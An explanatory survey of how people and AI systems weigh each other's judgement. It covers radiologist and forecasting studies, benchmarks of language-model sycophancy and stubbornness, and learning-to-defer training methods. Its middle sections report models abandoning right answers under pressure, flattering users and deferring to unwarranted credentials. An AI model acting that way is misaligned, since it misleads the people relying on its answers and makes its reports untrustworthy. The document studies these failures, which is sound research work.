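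An assistant can fall into naive advice weighting too. If it can't tell one job from another, the best it can do is give the machinist's advice a fixed weight based on their past errors. Once the machinist mentions a chip, the assistant can tell that this job is different, and moving a quarter of the way towards 480 would be a mistake. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes research on 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer. The lead researcher, Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, concluded that the key is to help planners decide when they need to intervene.

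### Radiologists who were given both

If people and algorithms have different information, they should be able to do better together than either does alone, which is called complementarity. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

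The AI had none of the clinical history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Such history can change what an X-ray means. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is likely to be pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist who had the clinical history would have reached 0.88, so working together could have improved on the AI alone.

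Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to the radiologists' average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the standard. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their assessments 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologists were unsure themselves. The predictions made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain and when the radiologists were already confident, with good reason, that the patient didn't have the condition, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

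Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise their beliefs. If $O$ stands for the odds that the patient has a condition, the radiologist's final odds follow

$$\log O_{\text{final}} = b \cdot \log L_{\text{AI}} + d \cdot \log O_{\text{own}},$$

where $O_{\text{own}}$ is the odds before seeing the AI's prediction and $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the factor by which that prediction should multiply them. For someone who reasons perfectly, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and $L_{\text{AI}}$ includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knew. The real radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight, so that $b$ was less than $d$. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just looked at.

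Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone sees the X-ray. The radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 70%. The AI also estimates 70%, based entirely on the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 70%. Treating the two estimates as independent would raise the chance to 84%. A radiologist who made this mistake but gave the AI's estimate only half the weight that independent evidence deserves would arrive at 78%, which is still too high. A radiologist can therefore give an AI's estimate too little weight by one standard and still be influenced by it more than they should be.

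Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse the same problem mathematically and call this kind of double counting "correlation neglect". In their model, whether AI assistance helps depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has. A second opinion adds very little if it agrees with the first because both rest on the same shadow.

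Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists actually combined the evidence, most patients would be best assessed by a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist with AI assistance. Many more patients would benefit from the combination if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that used only the X-ray, so radiologists would have less extra information to contribute alongside a newer system that also used the clinical history.

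The radiologists' results were not unusual. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. It typically led to worse results on decisions, while tasks such as writing showed more benefit. The experiments, from 2020 to 2023, mostly tested how people used advice from AI, rather than how an AI system might use advice from people.

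Complementarity may be easier to achieve when a formula combines the human and machine judgments. At Canyon, a machine learning forecast had 24% less error than the experts' forecasts, and a forecast that combined machine learning with the experts' predictions reduced the error by a further 14%. The experts' predictions were less accurate than the model's, but they contained information it could use. Similarly, a machinist might do best by reporting what they hear and letting the assistant work out what it means for the feed, as long as the assistant has enough past cases to learn from.

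### What the bare fact of an override tells an assistant

Suppose the assistant sees only that the machinist has turned the feed down. If it knows how often this machinist does so, it can at least work out the most that the override could mean. Of 1,000 recommendations, let 100 be wrong. A machinist who overrides 500 of them can have caught at most 100 mistakes, so no more than 20% of the overrides can be correct. In general,

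$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{override}) \le \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{override})}.$$

The buyers at the car-parts retailer rejected more than half of the algorithm's suggestions, so a rejected suggestion could not have been twice as likely to be wrong as the average suggestion. A machinist who changes the dial setting on only one job in 20 could be right every time. The assistant doesn't know that the machinist is right, because a rare override can be a whim, but it has more reason to stop and ask than it would with one of the buyers' rejections.

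An override deserves more weight when the assistant has little data on an alloy than when the job is a bracket the shop has cut thousands of times, just as the car-parts buyers were worth following on new products. If a machinist starts overriding everything in the week after a cutter broke, including jobs unlike the one that failed, loss of confidence is a more likely explanation than knowledge the assistant lacks.

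The assistant should be careful about inferring what a practitioner believes from the size of a change. A machinist who turns the feed down to 560 may think 560 is right, or may think 480 is right and have chosen 560 as a compromise with the assistant. The participants who could adjust a prediction by 10 percentiles made larger changes than those who could adjust it by 2, so the size of a change partly depends on how much adjustment is allowed.

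When a machinist overrides the assistant's settings, that is a reason to ask what the assistant has failed to take into account, and to record the answer with the job so that the shop can later check which kinds of override were worth following. The override alone doesn't show that the machinist knows something the assistant doesn't, or that the machinist is averse to algorithms. To conclude that the machinist is averse, the assistant would need evidence that the machinist knew its settings were better for this kind of job and had no relevant private information or different aim.

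## Measuring how language models respond to expert disagreement

How a language model assistant reacts to an objection depends largely on its training, even when a formula exists for weighing the objection correctly. Researchers have been measuring these reactions for several years. Most of them study sycophancy, which means giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. In a typical test, the model answers a question correctly, the user says the answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model gives in.

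### Why counting surrenders rewards stubbornness

If the user in a test is always wrong, every change of answer counts as a mistake, and a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. That model would also ignore a machinist who had just seen a crack in the cutter. A model that weighs objections well would be more useful to the machinist, but it can't score higher on the test.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports how OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, responded when its answers were challenged. When it had to give its final answer straight away, it never abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. It would look immune to pressure if only its right answers were counted. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

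Some newer tests count both sycophancy and stubbornness as errors. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) asks a model each question in four ways: on its own, with unsupported pressure from the user, with a passage that supports a different answer, and with both the pressure and the passage. The researchers decide in advance that the passage changes the right answer and the pressure does not. A model is sycophantic if it adopts the user's unsupported answer, and stubborn if it keeps its original answer despite the passage. *FIGS* (2026), a set of 500 conversational scenarios, also distinguishes yielding to unwarranted pressure from correctly changing course.

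### Resisting users and resisting good sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) that the two errors are connected. In-context updating happens when a model revises its answer because of information supplied during the conversation. On their account, sycophancy happens when this useful process gives a user's claim too much weight.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option tempting, they chose the one that another model picked as most plausible.

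The researchers then attributed the claim to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model had called. The models followed false claims from all of these. They followed credible sources much more often than the user, and the user more often than an acquaintance with no credentials. In other prompts, the researchers described the source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as this figure rose. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's.

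Telling the models that only a factual grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference. This suggests the models used the user's claim as evidence and were not merely giving answers the user would like.

In the next comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrong, and on those the user or source endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that counted only how often a model gave in to the user, but it also accepted a credible source's answer much less often, including when that answer was correct. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5, although it still accepted most of the users' unsupported claims.

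A confident model can be right to reject even a good source, so these figures don't prove that Opus 5 is stubborn. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. Suppose a source answers ten-option questions correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. A model that gave its own answer a 95% chance before seeing the source's answer should keep it if it gave the source's option a 1% chance, but switch if it gave that option 3%. We can't tell how often Opus 5 should have switched without knowing how likely it considered each option.

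Shapira and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also changed one model at a time. They added instructions such as "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back", and in two small open models they also altered the internal activity associated with following the user. Although the instructions mentioned only users, these measures made models less likely to follow credible sources too. The reduction in following users and the reduction in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the four larger models and 0.90 in the open ones.

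### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight $w$, they estimated what would happen to a sycophantic reply if they set that weight to zero:

$$\Delta \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how unlikely the model is to give the reply, so a large positive $\Delta$ means removing the weight should make the reply rarer. They averaged $\Delta$ over 512 examples of the model giving in to a user, none of which mentioned an expert or a textbook. They then protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-ranking of the remaining weights to zero, out of billions in each model.

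Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time on new questions, down from 57.4%. When the user pushed back after Llama had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Its general abilities hardly changed; for example, its accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 85.0% to 84.4%.

But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported. In Llama, this shift fell by 35% for a user's false claim and by 53% for a reliable source's correct claim, so the model lost more of the useful updating than of the harmful kind. Qwen did better, with falls of 42% and 25%.

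When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%, while repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. Giving in to users and deferring to reliable sources therefore depend on only some of the same weights, so it may be possible to train a model to do less of the first without making it ignore good sources.

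### Room to reconsider

The prompts in these experiments on the four larger models asked only for an option letter. Lee's study, published in November 2026, suggests that this restriction matters. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply before giving a final answer. Lee limited some replies to 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and others to 1,024, which was usually enough for the model to finish.

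| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic exams | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic exams | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic exams | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic exams | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
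| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

The challenge raised accuracy in all three comparisons when the models gave full replies, but left it unchanged or slightly lower when they gave short ones. With full replies, the models corrected more of their wrong answers but still abandoned right answers almost as often.

Lee also tested whether the same internal signal underlies correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. Lee trained a simple predictor on the models' internal states to identify which wrong answers they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. The predictor improved on a prediction based on the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but added nothing when replies were full. The two behaviours therefore seem not to share a signal once a model can finish its reasoning.

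Lee's results do not refute those of Shapira and colleagues. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the only challenge came from a user who offered no alternative answer. Shapira and colleagues used much stronger models and many kinds of source, but did not allow a written argument. Some of the link between sycophancy and useful updating may come from forcing models to answer at once, and it is unknown how much of the link would remain in a leading model that can write a full reply.

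Lee's results also give a condition for when a challenge helps. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a challenge, and $k$ the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive only if

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

For Qwen3-4B on academic exams with full replies, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / 0.568, or about 76%. The model was right 66% of the time, so the challenges helped. A model that was right 95% of the time and reacted in the same way would lose about 11 points of accuracy, because nearly all the answers it could change would already be right.

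Lee challenged every answer, so the challenge itself contained no information about whether the answer was right. A good machinist is more selective. If $s$ and $f$ are again the shares of wrong and right recommendations that the machinist objects to, the objections improve accuracy if

$$\frac{s}{f} \times \frac{c}{k} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A machinist who objects to 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones has $s/f = 12$. With Qwen3-4B's rates, $c/k$ is about 3.2, so the left side is about 38. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the right side is 19. This assistant would therefore benefit from reconsidering when this machinist objects, even though with the same tendency to reconsider it would lose 11 points under indiscriminate challenges.

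### Measuring how far a model leans

An assistant can also give way without changing its answer. It might first say that 640 is safe and then, after the machinist objects, say that 640 is probably safe but slower might be wise. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this kind of partial shift.

They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, such as whether social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim, the users in the prompts ranged from sceptical to convinced. Two language models acting as judges estimated the probability $v$ that the user seemed to give the claim and the probability $c$ that the reply expressed. The researchers then fitted a line for each claim:

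$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. If a model scores 20 and the user goes from 50% to 90% sure, a reply that would have expressed 50% confidence will express about 61%.

In ordinary conversation, the leading models of August 2026 scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5, statistically indistinguishable from zero) to 28 (GLM-5.2), with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. All 18 models scored higher when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that disagrees can write the report and still point out the doubtful assumption.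 An assistant in a machine shop may be in a similar position when a machinist types in a feed rate instead of asking about it.

The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a model should score zero on this test. That score would be wrong for an assistant advising someone who can hear the cut. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on the test.

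### When the user claims a profession

*Why LLMs Give In*, by Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), reports the largest recent test in which users claim a profession. The researchers took 500 questions based on American government health websites and wrote a plausible false answer to each. In 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, a user identified as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson asserted the false answer.

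When users objected to a correct answer, the models gave in to laypeople 5.1% of the time, nurses 5.8%, medical students 8.2% and physicians 9.0%. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 1.23 times as high for nurses as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 2.62 times as high for physicians. Medical students therefore had more influence than qualified nurses, which is hard to justify as a response to expertise.

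The models were more likely to give in to a bare objection than to one with invented evidence. They gave in 8.7% of the time when the user offered no support, 6.6% when the user cited a fake article and 5.7% when the user cited fake guidelines. When the false claim appeared in the user's first message instead, fake evidence made the models more likely to accept it. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered can use its second reply to examine the user's evidence, whereas a bare objection leaves it only its own answer to examine. Two models that wrote out their reasoning gave in less than 2% of the time when little of that reasoning re-examined their own answer, but about 77% of the time when more than 40% of it did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the benefit of Lee's longer replies may depend on how the model uses them.

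In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) added a user's wrong suggestion to medical exam questions. DeepSeek V3.1, a 2025 model, lost 4.2 points of accuracy when the user gave no credentials and 19.8 when the user claimed to be a medical expert. GPT-OSS-120b lost only 0.3 and 1.6 points in the same two conditions. Models resisted the wrong suggestion much better when the user's expertise appeared in the developer's instructions instead of the user's own message. Christophe and colleagues regard this as a risk, since a model's reliability shouldn't depend on where a doctor's credentials appear.

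*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested how five chatbots respond when a prompt attributes a wrong diagnosis to a specialist other than the user. The study used 200 cases, half with an image and half in words alone. Without any hint, the chatbots were right in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases. When the prompt added that a radiologist had called the finding consistent with a wrong diagnosis, they were right in only 28.5% to 44.0%. The odds of sycophancy were 2.92 times as high with the radiologist's opinion as when the same diagnosis came without a named expert. The chatbots' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

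In all three studies, the suggested answer was always wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) also included correct endorsements, and found that higher-ranking endorsers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. On medical questions, misleading endorsements lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 1.9 points at one end of the expertise scale and 35.6 at the other. Giving higher-ranking endorsers more influence is reasonable if they tend to have better judgement, but a study that includes only wrong endorsements will make it look like a pure defect.

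### What exam questions leave out

A model can usually answer an exam question using its training and the text of the question. A user's claim to be a nurse may be evidence of their medical knowledge, but it doesn't give them an observation that the model lacks, because there is no patient to observe. In Alur and colleagues' notation, such tests contain the record $X$ but no private information $U$. This is an inference from how the tests work, not a result the researchers report.

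A hospital can learn only a limited amount from tests that measure how often a model gives in to false claims about textbook facts. A low rate shows that the model resists those claims, but not whether it would listen to a nurse at the bedside who says that a patient looks wrong.

The dental study is a partial exception. In the written cases, a real radiologist would probably have seen the image, while the chatbot had only a description of it. The chatbots were also told that the opinion came from a specialist, and without that opinion they were wrong in at least 35% of cases. The specialist's opinion was always wrong, but some of the shifts towards it that Geduk and colleagues count as sycophancy may have been reasonable on the evidence the chatbots had.

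### A better test

A test of calibrated deference should vary both whether the practitioner was right and whether they had access to something the assistant did not. Most sycophancy tests cover only one of the four resulting combinations, in which the user is wrong and had access to nothing the model lacked.

Researchers could build such a test around a simulated machine shop. The simulation sets which jobs will break a cutter, then generates the machinist's objections at rates the researchers choose. In some cases the machinist is standing at the mill and can hear the cut. In others the machinist is in the office with the same job sheet as the assistant, and objects equally often whether or not the job will break a cutter. The researchers tell the assistant where the machinist is, how earlier objections turned out and what each mistake would cost. The machinist may say only "it sounds wrong"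 at the mill, or "I don't like it" in the office.

Suppose 640 is wrong on 10% of jobs and slowing down always solves the problem. The better choice in each case then follows from the calculation for weighing an objection as a warning:

| What the assistant knows about the machinist | Chance that 640 is wrong after an objection | If both mistakes cost the same | If wrongly keeping 640 costs six times as much |
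|---|---|---|---|
| At the mill, few false alarms | 57% | Slow down | Slow down |
| At the mill, many false alarms | 18% | Keep 640 | Slow down |
| In the office | 10% | Keep 640 | Keep 640 |

An assistant would respond the same way throughout if it reacted only to the word "machinist" or if it had learned never to give in without a reason.

Several details of the test's design could distort the results. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection names a specific answer. "It sounds wrong" and "it sounds wrong, use 480" should therefore be separate conditions. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that earlier medical tests did not vary how wrong the user's belief was, so the test should include a machinist who asks for 48 as well as one who asks for 480. The objection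 should sometimes come before the assistant's recommendation and sometimes after it, because Ping and colleagues found large differences between the two. The assistant should also have room for a full reply.

### Why warrant does not depend on who was right

The machinist who raises few false alarms is right in 60 of 105 objections, and the assistant has the same evidence in all of them. If the researchers scored the assistant by who turned out to be right, they would penalize it for deferring in the other 45 cases, even though that decision was just as sensible. Shapira and colleagues also judge an update by the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can be correct.

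Averaging over many cases shows whether a model defers appropriately only if the test contains right and wrong objections in realistic proportions. If researchers include only a machinist's mistaken objections, a model scores best by never listening to the machinist, however good the machinist's record is. Many sycophancy tests have this flaw because researchers choose questions on which the user is wrong.

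In real cases, it can be hard to tell which decision was warranted. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether medical models make a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. No clinically validated standard exists for when a handover is appropriate, so the study counts it as no decision, neither right nor wrong. A simulated shop avoids this problem because the researchers set the rates.

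### What to score

The test needs separate scores for warranted and unwarranted deference. The first is the share of cases calling for deference in which the assistant deferred, and the second is the share of all other cases in which it deferred. A good assistant scores high on the first and low on the second, while one that always defers scores 100% on both and one that never defers scores zero on both.

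Researchers should also report the average cost of the assistant's errors, because some errors matter more than others. Suppose wrongly keeping 640 costs the shop six times as much as slowing down needlessly. Ignoring the machinist who raises few false alarms then costs, on average, as much as three needless slowdowns. Ignoring the machinist who raises many false alarms costs only about a quarter as much as one needless slowdown, because that decision is nearly a toss-up. For quantities such as feed rates, researchers could measure how far the assistant's answer moves, using a slope like the Pander Score. The slope should be steeper when the machinist can hear the cut than when the machinist is in the office.

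A question deserves credit if its answer could improve the decision. Suppose both mistakes cost the same and the machinist with many false alarms makes 330 objections, of which 60 are correct. Without asking a question, the assistant should keep the speed at 640 and accept 60 mistakes. Suppose it instead asks whether the machinist has heard this sound before a break, and the machinist says yes in 45 of the 60 correct cases and 30 of the 270 false alarms. If the assistant slows down only after a yes, it makes 45 mistakes. The score should subtract the time the question takes. The simulated machinist's answers must come from the hidden facts of the case. A language model that made up plausible answers, as one did in the earlier version of Microsoft's diagnostic test, would make every question look less useful than it is.

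Finally, the researchers should record what happens to the cutters, how much time the shop loses, and whether the person understood the assistant. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), seven models answered requests for help from students and professors who had stated something false. The models disagreed in 65.3% of their replies, but the disagreement typically took up two or three lines out of about 47. When 300 people were shown some of the replies, English speakers recognised the false statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after reading indirect disagreement, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit correction. An assistant that mentions its doubts halfway down a long reply may therefore be scored as having held its position even though the machinist thinks it agreed.

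A simulated test can show whether an assistant gives proper weight to a machinist who can hear the cut, but not whether real machinists hear anything useful. For that, researchers need records of real objections and what followed, such as the Mayo Clinic's records of nurses' worry scores, paired with the verdicts of reviewers who had not seen the scores. They could give an assistant the nurse's score and the patient's chart as it stood when the nurse became worried, then ask whether to send a doctor.

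## Training an assistant to defer selectively

If an assistant defers too often, or to the wrong people, its developers can try to change this through training. Research on the problem began with systems much simpler than chatbots. These systems either make one prediction about each case or hand the case to a person.

### Counting the expert's mistakes

In an older method, rejection learning, a model loses points for each wrong answer and a fixed number of points for each case it passes to a person. It therefore passes on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, whoever receives them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) that the person may be even worse at those cases. For example, a model that looks for melanoma may be poor at recognising the kinds without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is worse at them. The paper's method, learning to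 defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the person's error on each case. It is equivalent to rejection learning only when the person does equally well on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out what such a system should do. Let $X$ be the record the system has of a case, $Y$ the right answer and $M$ the expert's answer. One part of the system, $h$, gives an answer, and another, $r$, equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers. The loss is

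$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[h(X) \neq Y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(X)=0] + \mathbf{1}[M \neq Y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(X)=1]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The system loses a point for its own mistake when it answers and for the expert's mistake when it defers.

Now take all the cases with the same record $x$. If the system answers, it does best to give the most probable answer, and it is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y P(Y=y \mid x)$. If it defers, it loses a point with probability $1 - P(M=Y \mid x)$. So it should defer when

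$$P(M = Y \mid X = x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y = y \mid X = x),$$

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this record as the system's best answer. If the assistant's best answer on titanium brackets is right 80% of the time and the machinist is right 85% of the time, it should leave titanium to the machinist.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Mozannar and Sontag train a neural network with one extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. Training always pushes the network towards the right answer, and also towards "defer" on cases where the expert was right. They proved that the network that minimises this training loss follows the rule above. Because one network learns both to answer and to defer, a model with limited capacity can concentrate on the cases that the expert finds hard.

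### A crack that is not in the record

Both papers allow for an expert who knows things outside the record. The system can learn that machinists do well on titanium, perhaps because they can hear the cut. But it decides whether to defer before the expert has said anything, using only $X$, so it can't react to what a particular machinist has just noticed.

The nervous machinist from the earlier example objects to 60 of 100 bad jobs and 270 of 900 good ones. If all 1,000 jobs look the same in the record, the rule never defers to this machinist, because the machinist's verdict is right on only 690 jobs and the recommended feed is right on 900. But suppose the machinist made 20 of the 60 correct objections after seeing a crack in the cutter, and never reports a crack that isn't there. An assistant that deferred only when the machinist reported a crack would get 920 jobs right. The rule misses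 all 20 because nothing in the record distinguishes those jobs from the rest.

A conversational assistant can get around this by treating what the machinist says as part of the record. It then applies the same rule, but compares the two chances of being right after the objection instead of before it. "There's a crack" and "it sounds wrong" become different inputs, and the assistant can learn how much weight to give each. A vague objection still carries only as much information as the machinist's past vague objections have carried.

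### Adapting to the expert at hand

A system that has learned from one machinist's decisions may misjudge the next one. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, built a system that adapts to a new expert after seeing a few of their decisions. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* describes a system that uses a few examples to profile a new expert's strengths. That system outperformed earlier methods on medical images and on photographs labelled by real people, particularly when the new expert was unlike those it had trained with. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids retraining by using a short assessment of each expert to send ambiguous cases to the most suitable one. It needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than methods that learn when to defer. A shop could similarly assess a new machinist by playing them recordings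 of twenty old cuts with known outcomes.

The same expert's performance also changes over a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's own system takes account of the time and the expert's recent results. On a task of sorting small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real people, it was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a system that ignored time. Replaying the real people's answers produced similar improvements, though one of the three gains was too small to distinguish from chance.

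Most of this gain came from learning when an expert usually tires. Withholding all information about the expert's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. That information helped more when the simulated expert had an unexpected lapse, but it still added at most 0.58 points. For an assistant in a machine shop, knowing that it is the tenth hour of the shift might be more useful than knowing how the last three objections turned out.

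All these systems use the expert's answer as it stands. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, point out that an inaccurate answer can still be informative, as when a weather forecaster follows every change in temperature but always predicts a few degrees too high. If $h$ is the system's own estimate and $M$ is the expert's, their system answers

$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h),$$

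where $\Delta$ is a correction that it learns from past disagreements. For a machinist whose figures are always 60 too low, $\Delta$ would be 60. If $\Delta$ instead removes 74% of the disagreement, the answer moves 26% of the way from the assistant's figure to the machinist's, which is the partial weighting that the formula for combining forecasts recommended in an earlier example. On four sets of data, the method had lower costs, including fees for consulting experts, than seven methods that left the expert's answers unchanged.

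The method assumes that the true outcome always becomes known and that consulting the expert doesn't affect it. These assumptions fit weather forecasting better than choosing a feed rate, because slowing the mill changes what happens to the cutter.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Chatbot developers instead first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then fine-tune it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it to give the kinds of replies that people or other models rated more highly (preference training). Many researchers attribute sycophancy to the last stage, because people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

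Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation in November 2026. They used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user disputed it, another how often it sided with a user's stated opinions, and the last how far it flattered people who asked for personal advice. These are the average scores of the three models, where higher means more sycophantic:

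| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers and its agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points.

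Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal pattern of activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples produced it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

Preference training may still contribute to the pattern. In all three models, the replies that raters had preferred produced more of it than the replies they had rejected. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and may have introduced the pattern that way. The opinion test also counts every agreement with the user as sycophancy, whatever the merits of the opinion. Still, changing only how raters score replies would leave the problem until late in training, so examples of good and bad deference belong in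 the fine-tuning data too.

### A training set of objections

Instructing a model to defer selectively is easier than training it to, but may not work. Lee instructed a small model not to change its answer without a reason, and this had no measurable effect on how often it abandoned right answers or corrected wrong ones. In the larger models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested, similar instructions reduced deference to users, but also to reliable sources.

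The simulated machine shop that would make a good test could also supply training examples. Each example would contain a job sheet, the assistant's recommendation, the machinist's record, and usually an objection. As in the test, some objections would be mistaken, and the machinist would sometimes be in the office instead of at the mill. The machinist's record should vary across examples and match how often their objections are right in the data, so that the assistant has to use the record instead of learning one response to the word "machinist".

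The assistant also needs practice at noticing when it lacks information. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model this practice by having it answer questions from a set of paragraphs. Two paragraphs held the facts needed for each answer, and the researchers removed both, one or neither. For the machine shop, developers could include a recording of the cut in only some training examples, so that the same objection adds information in some examples but not in others.

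Damani and colleagues had the model state how confident it was in each answer, and then rewarded it with

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - (c - \mathbf{1}[\text{right}])^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. The model gains a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result. This second part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities get the best average score. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

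$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model therefore does best to choose the answer with the highest $p$ and to state $p$ as its confidence.

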